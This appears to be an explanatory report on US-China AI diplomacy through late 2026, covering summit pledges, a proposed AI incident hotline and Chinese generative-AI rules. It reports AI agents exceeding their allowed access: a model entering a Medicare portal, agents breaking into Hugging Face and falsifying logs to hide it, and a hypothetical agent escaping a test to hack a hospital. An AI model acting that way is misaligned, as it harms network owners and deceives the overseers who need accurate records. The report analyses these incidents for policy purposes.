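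The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country may still use AI to detect incoming missiles, assess the threat or recommend a response. A leader with a few minutes to decide could, without breaking the pledge, order a launch because an AI-assisted warning system had made a mistake. The pledge is a political statement rather than a treaty, and it has no arrangements for checking compliance.

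### Why official talks lapsed until 2026

After Geneva, officials from the two countries held no AI dialogue for 28 months, partly because trade relations began to deteriorate within weeks of the Lima meeting. In December 2024, Biden expanded restrictions on chip technology, and China tightened controls on critical mineral exports to the United States. In April 2025, Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and China restricted exports of seven rare earth elements. The dispute eased only after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

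Many in the new administration also doubted that AI talks with China were worth having. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* reported that Trump's team was still divided in September 2026 over whether to negotiate at all, and that senior officials did not believe anyone could credibly enforce or verify an agreement.

Track-two talks continued in the meantime. In November 2025, more than 30 American and Chinese experts, including former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl, met in Dubai for the 13th round of a dialogue on AI and international security. They discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control", according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University.

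By the spring of 2026, the trade truce was holding, so the leaders could plan visits to each other's capitals. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Anthropic's release in April of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, had heightened concern at senior levels in both governments.

### Beijing, May 2026

Before Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering formal AI talks, with Bessent leading the American delegation. China had not yet chosen anyone to lead its side, according to *US and China consider official talks on artificial intelligence*.

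Bessent announced the result in a television interview. He said that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety and that the United States could discuss the subject because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Insider.gr's *Μπέσεντ* (2026) reports that the protocol would set out best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. It also reports that the two governments had signed the protocol, but Bessent described it as something they would create later.

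Bessent also doubted that the two sides would be having the same discussion if China were far ahead. If both countries reasoned this way and bargained only when ahead, they would never be willing to bargain at the same time.

A few days after the summit, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. Both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judges that Xi also wanted to use the summit to prolong the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls.

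The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit records an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Chinese officials have since added "respect" to that formula and describe the AI dialogue as an integral part of the relationship. This gives the dialogue both leaders' backing but may also make the talks easier to suspend if the two countries fall out over Taiwan or chips.

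Little happened over the next two months. In July, Chow reported that the governments had announced few details. Later that month, five people told Reuters that the governments were planning a session for September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The date, place, agenda and participants were still undecided, and Chinese ministries needed about a month to decide whom to send, according to Quartz (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators thought Washington was interested because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July.

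### New York and Washington, September 2026

A week before Xi arrived, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a session of the dialogue before the summit now appeared "entirely unlikely". He thought a stalemate probably suited both leaders.

The session was held after all, on 20 September, during trade talks at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered AI in one sentence at the end. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

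The Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI events that affect national security. Bessent argued that the world's two leading AI powers needed to be more open with each other. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the AI discussion had not touched on American export controls. These details come from *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News.

Diplomats and security officials led the Geneva talks, but the current negotiators, Bessent and He, are responsible for the economy. Both are close to their leaders and meet often, so the AI dialogue gets more senior attention than it did in 2024. But they are also bargaining over tariffs, soybeans and minerals, and either government could use the AI talks as leverage in that negotiation.

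Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese readout, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue, exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse". He also said they should draw on each other's strengths rather than guard against each other, presumably referring to American technology restrictions. According to the same readout, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it.

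Trump had sounded quite different that morning, when he wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Two days earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported these remarks and noted that the White House had not published its own readout by the next morning. The only official record of Trump's warmer words at that point was therefore Chinese.

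Late on 25 September the White House released a fact sheet announcing a communication channel for incidents and a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the dialogue's next meeting by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what type of incident the channel was for or what a warning would contain. Both governments confirmed the channel. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

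On 28 September, reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China was willing to continue it but wanted the UN to be the main channel for global governance (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The two governments therefore disagree about where global rules should come from, although both support talking to each other.

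Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that these modest results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. McGuire still thought the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

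### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that in the next stage he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This agenda was broader than the one in May, which was mainly about terrorists and criminals.

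Trump was less specific. Before leaving for Asia, he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Then, three days before the summit, his administration tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips.

The leaders met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Afterwards, Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have guardrails, at least minimal ones. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they hadn't gone into definitions, HuffPost Greece reported, citing Reuters.

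Within hours, some of the press was describing this as an agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) opens by reporting that the two leaders agreed to establish such guardrails, but its source is the NBC interview and it cites no official text. No such text has surfaced from either government. The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains only a call by Xi for the two countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The public record supports only the claim that Trump described a shared sentiment. On the same day, he told the APEC summit that he would not allow rules meant to control or stifle the technology.

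### The understanding on military AI

Bessent made a more specific claim on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved when armed forces use AI, and counted this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) has his exact words. They amount to three different rules:

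- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

If an automatic gun protected a warship from missiles, the first rule would require a person to take part every time it fired, which might be too slow to save the ship. Under the second, the gun could probably fire by itself, since shooting down one missile is hardly a major action. The third applies only to the start of an operation, so AI could choose the targets once a commander had ordered an attack.

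"Involved" is just as vague. It could mean that an officer weighs the evidence and makes the decision, or that the officer has a few seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than an enemy. He argued that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

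It is also unclear how much Xi agreed to. VOA reported that the understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese readout does not mention military AI, and Xi's line about human control is almost the same as the one in the September readout. Xi may have repeated a general principle that Trump agreed with, and Bessent may have later described the exchange in more specific terms. It is also possible that the leaders did discuss military operations and that China preferred not to publish a commitment affecting its armed forces. In either case, the United States could not point to a Chinese text if it later accused China of breaking the understanding.

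China does sometimes put its views on military AI in writing. On 25 November, less than a week later, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting stronger multilateral governance of military AI, according to United Daily News' *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI* (2026). The statement does not limit any weapon or operation, so it was much easier to sign than a written version of Bessent's rules would be.

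### How the two sides describe the same meetings

The Lima pledge is the only item for which the two governments published matching wording on what their armed forces or AI systems may do. Their accounts of the other items partly overlap.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Objection to American restrictions |
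| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A future protocol to keep models from non-state actors (Bessent) | A dialogue on AI governance |
| Washington, September 2026 | A Super Intelligence Dialogue by November and an incident channel | Continued dialogue, an incident channel, joint prevention of misuse, human control of AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Minimal guardrails (Trump) and humans in military decisions (Bessent) | Xi's call for coordination on safety risks and human control |

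American claims about the 2026 meetings come largely from interviews, in which Trump and Bessent speak loosely and with a domestic audience in mind. Chinese readouts are carefully drafted and usually present a position as what Xi said, not as what both leaders accepted. A promise that appears only in an American interview is therefore weak evidence of a Chinese commitment, and a Chinese readout is equally weak evidence of what Trump will do, given what he posted on the morning of the September summit.

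Even the shared vocabulary is partial. Xinhua's English reports of 28 September and 19 November still have "AI" rather than "super intelligence".

### The November session and the plans for Miami

The White House had promised another dialogue session by November. On 17 November it was still pending, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A few days later, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reported that the two sides had confirmed the session for 27 November and that their teams had been working out the agenda and participants online and in person.

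By 5 December there was no public sign that the session had taken place. China's Commerce Ministry does announce smaller meetings. It described an agricultural working group's discussions the day after the group met in Beijing in late November, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. The ministry's silence on AI suggests that the session was delayed. But officials may have met again without publicity, since Xinhua had given the September session only a single sentence.

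The next opportunity is the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi plans to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). A meeting there would be their fourth of the year. The expected topics are trade, AI regulation and Taiwan, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' website. Neither government has published a proposed AI agreement for the summit.

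Trade is likely to take up most of the time because the truce expires on 10 January 2027. The leaders still have to agree on extending it and on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods from each country. Shortly before the summit, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China. Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Washington, said on 3 December that he hoped the Miami meeting would end the year well and that 2027 would be a "year of implementation". His four priorities were meetings between the leaders, economic and law-enforcement cooperation, careful handling of Taiwan, and coordination on global governance. AI presumably falls under the last, but Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触* (2026) does not report that he singled it out.

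### Why the nuclear pledge was easier than a limit on AI development

The Lima agreement didn't require either country to give up anything it wanted. The United States already had a policy of human control, and no Chinese leader has an obvious reason to let software decide whether to start a nuclear war. A limit on AI development would require both governments to give up far more, since they expect the technology to make them richer and militarily stronger.

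Keeping the nuclear pledge also involves few people. Governments own their nuclear weapons and control them through a short chain of command, so a president can keep the pledge by giving orders. Private companies build most frontier models, so to limit those models, each government would have to adopt domestic rules and be willing to enforce them. Trump has repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI development.

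The nuclear pledge is fairly easy to define, at least at the moment of decision, because either a person or a machine decides whether to use nuclear weapons. AI abilities increase by degrees, so negotiators would have to choose a limit and then defend it as training methods improved.

Cheating is also a smaller worry with the nuclear pledge. Neither country can inspect the other's launch procedures to confirm that a human is in charge, but a country that secretly let a machine make the decision would mainly endanger itself, whereas secretly breaking a limit on AI development might give it a decisive lead. American officials' doubts about verification are therefore a much stronger objection to a development limit than to the pledge.

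Finally, the pledge did not change the balance between the two arsenals, whereas a limit on AI could either preserve the American lead or give China time to close it, depending on where negotiators set the limit. Experts disagree about how interested Beijing is in an agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that China seems more willing to discuss one as it appears to fall behind. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security called it a "huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, particularly from a position of disadvantage.

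Bessent's military understanding falls somewhere between the nuclear pledge and a limit on development in how much it would constrain the two countries. A rule that a person must order the start of a major operation would barely constrain either one. If a person had to take part in every AI-assisted decision, both militaries would lose speed, which is a large part of why armed forces want AI. This may be why neither government has written down which rule it accepts.

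## How a warning channel for AI incidents would work

Each government announced the incident channel in a single sentence after the September 2026 summit. The White House called it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version uses "AI" instead of "SI" but otherwise means the same; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Neither government defined an incident, and no fuller text is public.

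Bessent has since said that either government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the original American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a wider version, in which a government might also warn of a rogue AI operating anywhere in the world. Washington might then tell Beijing about a Chinese model that Beijing didn't know had escaped, which Bessent's description would not cover.

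| Step | What officials have said | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "serious" incident | The threshold, and whether military systems count |
| Decision to warn | Nothing | Who decides, and how quickly |
| Message | It should be prompt | What it must contain |
| Recipient | The other government | Which office, and whether someone is always on duty |
| Questions | Nothing | What the recipient may ask, and whether the sender must answer |
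| Follow-up | Later talks could cover responses to uncontrollable agents | Whether either side must do anything |

The entry on follow-up comes from Bessent's remarks in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In May, a senior American official told reporters that the channel's form was "yet to be determined", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). As far as the public record shows, that was still largely true in early December.

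It is unclear which part of each government the channel belongs to. The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, but China's Commerce Ministry did not say whether the channel is too, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. An incident involving a malfunctioning AI-controlled drone might instead fall under the memorandum on military crisis communications, which CBS News reported the two countries have agreed to sign.

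### What earlier hotlines did in practice

Berkowitz notes that some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The original link between Washington and Moscow, which opened in August 1963, was a pair of teletype machines rather than a telephone. It was meant to prevent delays like those of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the two leaders sometimes took many hours to arrive.

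*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) shows that the Washington–Moscow hotline could make a crisis worse as well as better. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the two governments exchanged 20 messages. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to assure Moscow that he also wanted a ceasefire. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, complained that Johnson's information about the fighting was wrong and then threatened military action. Johnson responded by moving a fleet towards Syria. Four years later, during the India–Pakistan war, Henry Kissinger sent a hotline message to keep up the pressure on Moscow. Leaders could also ignore the line, as they did in the tense weeks before the 1967 war.

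The US–Soviet accidents agreement of 1971 is a closer model for AI because it specified when a government had to send a warning. Each side had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to give advance notice of some missile launches. The threshold for warning about an incident was the risk of war rather than a technical measure, and because unexplained incidents were covered, a government could not wait until it had an explanation. Public information about how the hotline was used is incomplete, so it is hard to judge how much the accident rules mattered. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a similar agreement for AI, with advance notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems.

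Since 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have also had Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange standardised messages around the clock, mostly about arms control treaties. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that a government knows what it has done with its own nuclear weapons, but the company that built a frontier AI system is the first to know when it misbehaves, which limits how well this model would work for AI.

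The United States and China already have several hotlines, including one between their leaders from 1998, a military telephone link from 2008 and a cyber hotline from 2016. The military link reportedly helped in 2020, when Chinese commanders feared a surprise American attack. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, allegedly told his counterpart that he would call ahead if an attack were coming.

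At other times Chinese officials have not wanted to talk. In 2021, after Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin sought contact with General Xu Qiliang, China's Defence Ministry said that Washington shouldn't claim to want a hotline while building up its forces in the region, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). In February 2023, when a suspected Chinese spy balloon drifted over the United States, Chinese officials at first did not answer American diplomats' questions and then shared information slowly, according to RSIS, a Singapore research institute. After the Americans shot the balloon down, Austin called his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Wei declined the call, The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reports, and his ministry said Washington had not created the proper atmosphere.

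In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Beijing could fix this problem by letting a duty officer acknowledge a message and ask basic questions without permission. Chinese leaders also tend to see a hotline as a way for Americans to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation, as Fortune (2023) explained. This suspicion is harder to fix, because an American warning that an American AI system has accidentally broken into a Chinese network is the kind of message Beijing distrusts.

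### A hypothetical break-in at a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. The agent gets out of the test environment and breaks into the network of a Chinese hospital, where some computers stop working.

The US government can't warn anyone about a break-in until the company notices and reports it. Al-Sayed writes that the government relies largely on voluntary cooperation and that some recent break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

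One case gives some idea of how long a warning might be delayed. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, at least two months later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

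Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack. If there were a similar delay in the hospital case, the hospital's security staff might well find the intruder first. The first message on the channel would then be an angry question from Beijing about an event Washington had never heard of.

If the company reported promptly, American officials would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Under that test, the break-in would count as soon as it happened. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital and forcing it to close. To apply that test, officials would first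 have to find out what the failed computers were used for. Under the original American proposal, they would have to decide whether the closure of one hospital affected national security. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's test but probably not the other two.

A low threshold for warnings would require the governments to send more of them and make more awkward admissions, while a high threshold would delay each warning until someone had measured the damage. The governments could combine the two by sending a brief notice when an agent gains access and a fuller one if it causes harm.

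Some dangerous incidents don't involve a break-in. In spring 2026 an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026), which draws on a CNN investigation. Because no AI system gained access to anything Chinese and the Americans did not seize the ship, a rule based on access or harm would not have required a warning, although this error came much closer to starting a war than the Medicare breach did.

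Next, someone in Washington would have to approve the message. Triolo expects both sides to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at their existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that the two leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Officials could probably handle an incident at a hospital without involving the leaders, unless patients died.

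The first message could be short. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, suggests that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. To help the hospital, the message would also have to specify the network, the time of the break-in, the internet addresses the agent used and whether the agent was still running. It wouldn't need to name the model or explain how it got out. Al-Sayed thinks agreeing on a standard form for such messages could usefully force the two governments to work through technical and organisational questions.

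On the Chinese side, the message would have to reach whoever could disconnect the hospital's computers. If the receiving office had to consult the leadership first, as Freeman describes, the agent might have days to spread.

Beijing could then reasonably ask whether the agent had copied itself or entered other Chinese networks, and whether the company still had the stolen data. It would probably also ask for the agent's full logs and the name of the model, which could reveal what American systems can do. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information, so they would do well to agree in advance which questions the sender must answer.

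There is no public account of what would happen after that. The company might delete the stolen data and help repair the network, but no rule requires it to or determines who would pay. The two governments have not said whether they would record the case, for instance in the international incident registry that some experts have proposed.

### Telling an accident from an attack

Sisson divides AI incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. The victim usually can't tell which has happened. An investigator in the hospital could see which weakness the agent exploited and perhaps trace the agent to a data centre in the United States. But an agent that behaves unexpectedly during a test may use the same techniques as a state's hackers, and criminals can also rent American servers.

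An agent may even try to hide its activity. According to VOA, OpenAI's agents falsified logs to try to conceal what they were doing when they broke into Hugging Face. To an outsider, that would look like a covert operation. The best evidence that nobody ordered the break-in would be the company's test instructions and internal records, which are in the country under suspicion.

Beijing would also know that a government behind a deliberate attack has a strong reason to call it an accident. An American warning would be more believable if it arrived before the hospital had noticed anything, because a government running a secret operation would not normally expose it. The same warning would be much less believable after China had made an accusation. A faster warning would therefore be more credible and could also prevent more damage.

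A mistake about a single hospital is unlikely to start a war. The danger is greater if an agent enters a military network, or if both sides use automated defences. Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might interpret the response as an attack and retaliate. Al-Sayed adds that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, possibly including cyberattacks.

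### Reasons to stay silent

The company in the hospital case would have good reasons to say nothing. A report could bring lawsuits, a criminal investigation and the loss of customers, and if the hospital didn't notice the break-in, the company might never have to report it. To send a warning, the US government would have to admit to a rival that it had failed to supervise one of its own companies and that an American model could get into that kind of network. The warning might also give Beijing a pretext for retaliation. A warning would be even less likely if the agent belonged to an intelligence agency.

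China would face similar incentives if a Chinese agent broke into an American hospital. Victims may also prefer silence, because complaining would reveal which intrusions they can detect. On sharing technology, Trump told reporters after the September summit, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", which suggests that officials would be cautious about technical details.

Legal protection for companies that report quickly would probably bring in more warnings, but it would also let some escape the consequences of careless testing. Al-Sayed already worries that a channel between governments would draw attention away from the developers responsible.

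### Whether a poor channel is better than none

A hotline costs little compared with a crisis, but governments have to set it up before they need it. Miller calls it an insurance policy worth having despite its limits. Even if a government can only say that it doesn't know the cause of an incident, that message might persuade the other government to wait a few hours before responding. Ruhl sees China's record of ignoring calls as a reason to put more effort into hotlines, since the two countries have yet to develop the habit of using them.

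Some Chinese defence scholars fear that having a way to calm crises could embolden an adversary to take more risks, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. That seems more plausible for armed forces than for AI companies, which are unlikely to test their models less carefully because two governments have a hotline. Politicians are more likely to take false comfort from the channel, and could point to it instead of requiring companies to report incidents. Al-Sayed argues that such a channel is pointless unless the companies are regulated.

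Without rules requiring companies to report incidents, a government could still use the channel to pass on whatever it happened to learn, but the channel could also do harm. If Beijing found an American AI agent in a hospital's computer systems and had received no warning, it might conclude that the break-in was deliberate, when in fact the company had not told Washington. The two governments could reduce that risk by stating openly that the absence of a warning does not prove an incident was deliberate. They could also exchange regular test messages, which would at least show whether anyone answers.

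## How China regulates generative AI

A Chinese company must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before releasing a chatbot to the public. The company has to screen its training data, test the finished model with a large set of questions and file the results. Most of these checks concern what the chatbot says, especially about politics. Chinese officials also worry about AI systems that hack, deceive their testers or escape control, but they have mostly expressed those worries in non-binding documents.

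### Which services need approval

The basic rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company only studies or lets its own staff use. If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face, the Interim Measures might not yet apply to its model.

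An earlier draft of the measures required a security assessment for every public service. The final version requires one only if a service could influence public opinion, according to Dawn's *China’s new rules on AI-generated content* (2023). The CAC also dropped a proposed fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $13,800). A company that breaks the measures faces a warning or suspension, unless it has also broken another law.

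A general chatbot can almost certainly influence public opinion, so its developer must complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing. In the assessment, the developer checks its data, model and safeguards and reports the results. In the filing, it tells the regulator what its algorithm does and how the service uses it. The CAC's provincial office reviews the model first, and the national CAC makes the final decision. Officials call the overall process a filing, but in practice the company needs their acceptance before it can launch. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the system as a licensing regime.

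### Screening the training data

The technical details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing process, so companies seeking approval have good reason to follow it. DeepSeek, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

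Before the company collects data from a website or a supplier, it must check a sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. It repeats the check after collecting the data and then filters all of it. To confirm that the filtering worked, people inspect at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable.

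If the company uses foreign data, it must mix it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, which the standard does not define. Foreign data includes anything from Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan. The company also needs people's consent to train on their personal information. It must regularly check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

### The question test

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, promotion of terrorism, and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones, matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical advice.

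The assessors build three banks of questions and test the model on samples from each:

| Questions | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to produce risky content, covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 graded by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable in each sample |
| The model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
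| The model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The largest of the three question banks must have at least 50 questions on each risk involving socialist values or discrimination, and at least 20 on each other risk. Assessors must update all three banks at least once a month. They grade the model's output before any filter removes bad answers, so a company can't pass just by adding a list of banned words.

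A chatbot that refused every sensitive question would fail, because the questions it should answer cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs". Companies therefore have to train their models to discuss these subjects in a way that officials accept.

The main text of the standard requires the 90% pass mark. The sizes of the banks and the two refusal rates come from an appendix of reference methods. The main text's only requirement on refusals is that the model refuse obviously extreme questions, or obvious attempts to elicit illegal content, and answer all others.

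The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to hack, design a weapon, deceive its developers or resist shutdown. A chatbot that explained how to make a bomb might fail under a catch-all item for illegal content. But a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That rate may be tolerable for biased remarks, but it would be far too high for instructions on making a pathogen.

The test also does not measure dangerous abilities. Testers who look for hacking skill try to find the most a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off. A model that has the skill but refuses to help hackers can pass the Chinese test, which matters most if the company publishes the weights.

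### Labels, incidents and enforcement

After the launch, the company must monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited content. It must also reassess the model after every important update.

Since 1 September 2025, binding rules have required labels on AI-generated content. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see, from implicit labels, which software reads in the file's metadata. An explicit label might be a watermark stating that AI made the picture. Both kinds help trace fakes, but they do not limit what a model can do.

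In October 2025 the national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI. The article promises state support for AI development and calls for better ethical rules and risk monitoring. It carries more legal weight than the CAC's measures, but it sets no test or limit for dangerous abilities.

China already has part of the domestic reporting system that an incident channel with the United States would depend on. Under rules from September 2025, most network operators must report larger cybersecurity incidents to the provincial CAC office within four hours. A companion guide for generative AI services lists serious violations of socialist core values and large data leaks as examples of major incidents. Providers should report such incidents immediately if they happen five times in 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or could harm society. An AI agent hacking a foreign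 hospital would not fit these examples well, though officials could presumably treat it as harmful to society.

The rules do not require companies to tell the public about incidents, so the government may learn of one long before anyone else does. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes how Z.ai set up a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then later removed it. The company now plans to publish such findings through state databases.

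Enforcement has followed the same priorities as the tests. Mondaq found that penalties were mainly for bad content and missing filings. In Shanghai, platforms working under the local regulator had removed more than 820,000 pieces of prohibited content and 2,700 AI agents by June 2025.

### What the safety frameworks add on loss of control

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers dangerous abilities far more extensively than the chatbot test, which comes from the same standards committee. The committee published version 1.0 of the framework in 2024, version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, ten days before Trump and Xi met in Washington. All three versions are guidance, so companies can legally ignore them.

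OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* summarises a comparison of the three versions by Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law. Version 1.0 concentrated on flaws in AI systems and risks from their use. Version 2.0 added wider consequences, such as effects on jobs and ethics, and principles for trustworthy AI. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* notes that the framework also includes the possibility that advanced AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. Two of the scientists' red lines from Beijing cover the same behaviour, but the framework treats it as a risk to manage and contains no instruction for developers to stop if a model shows it.

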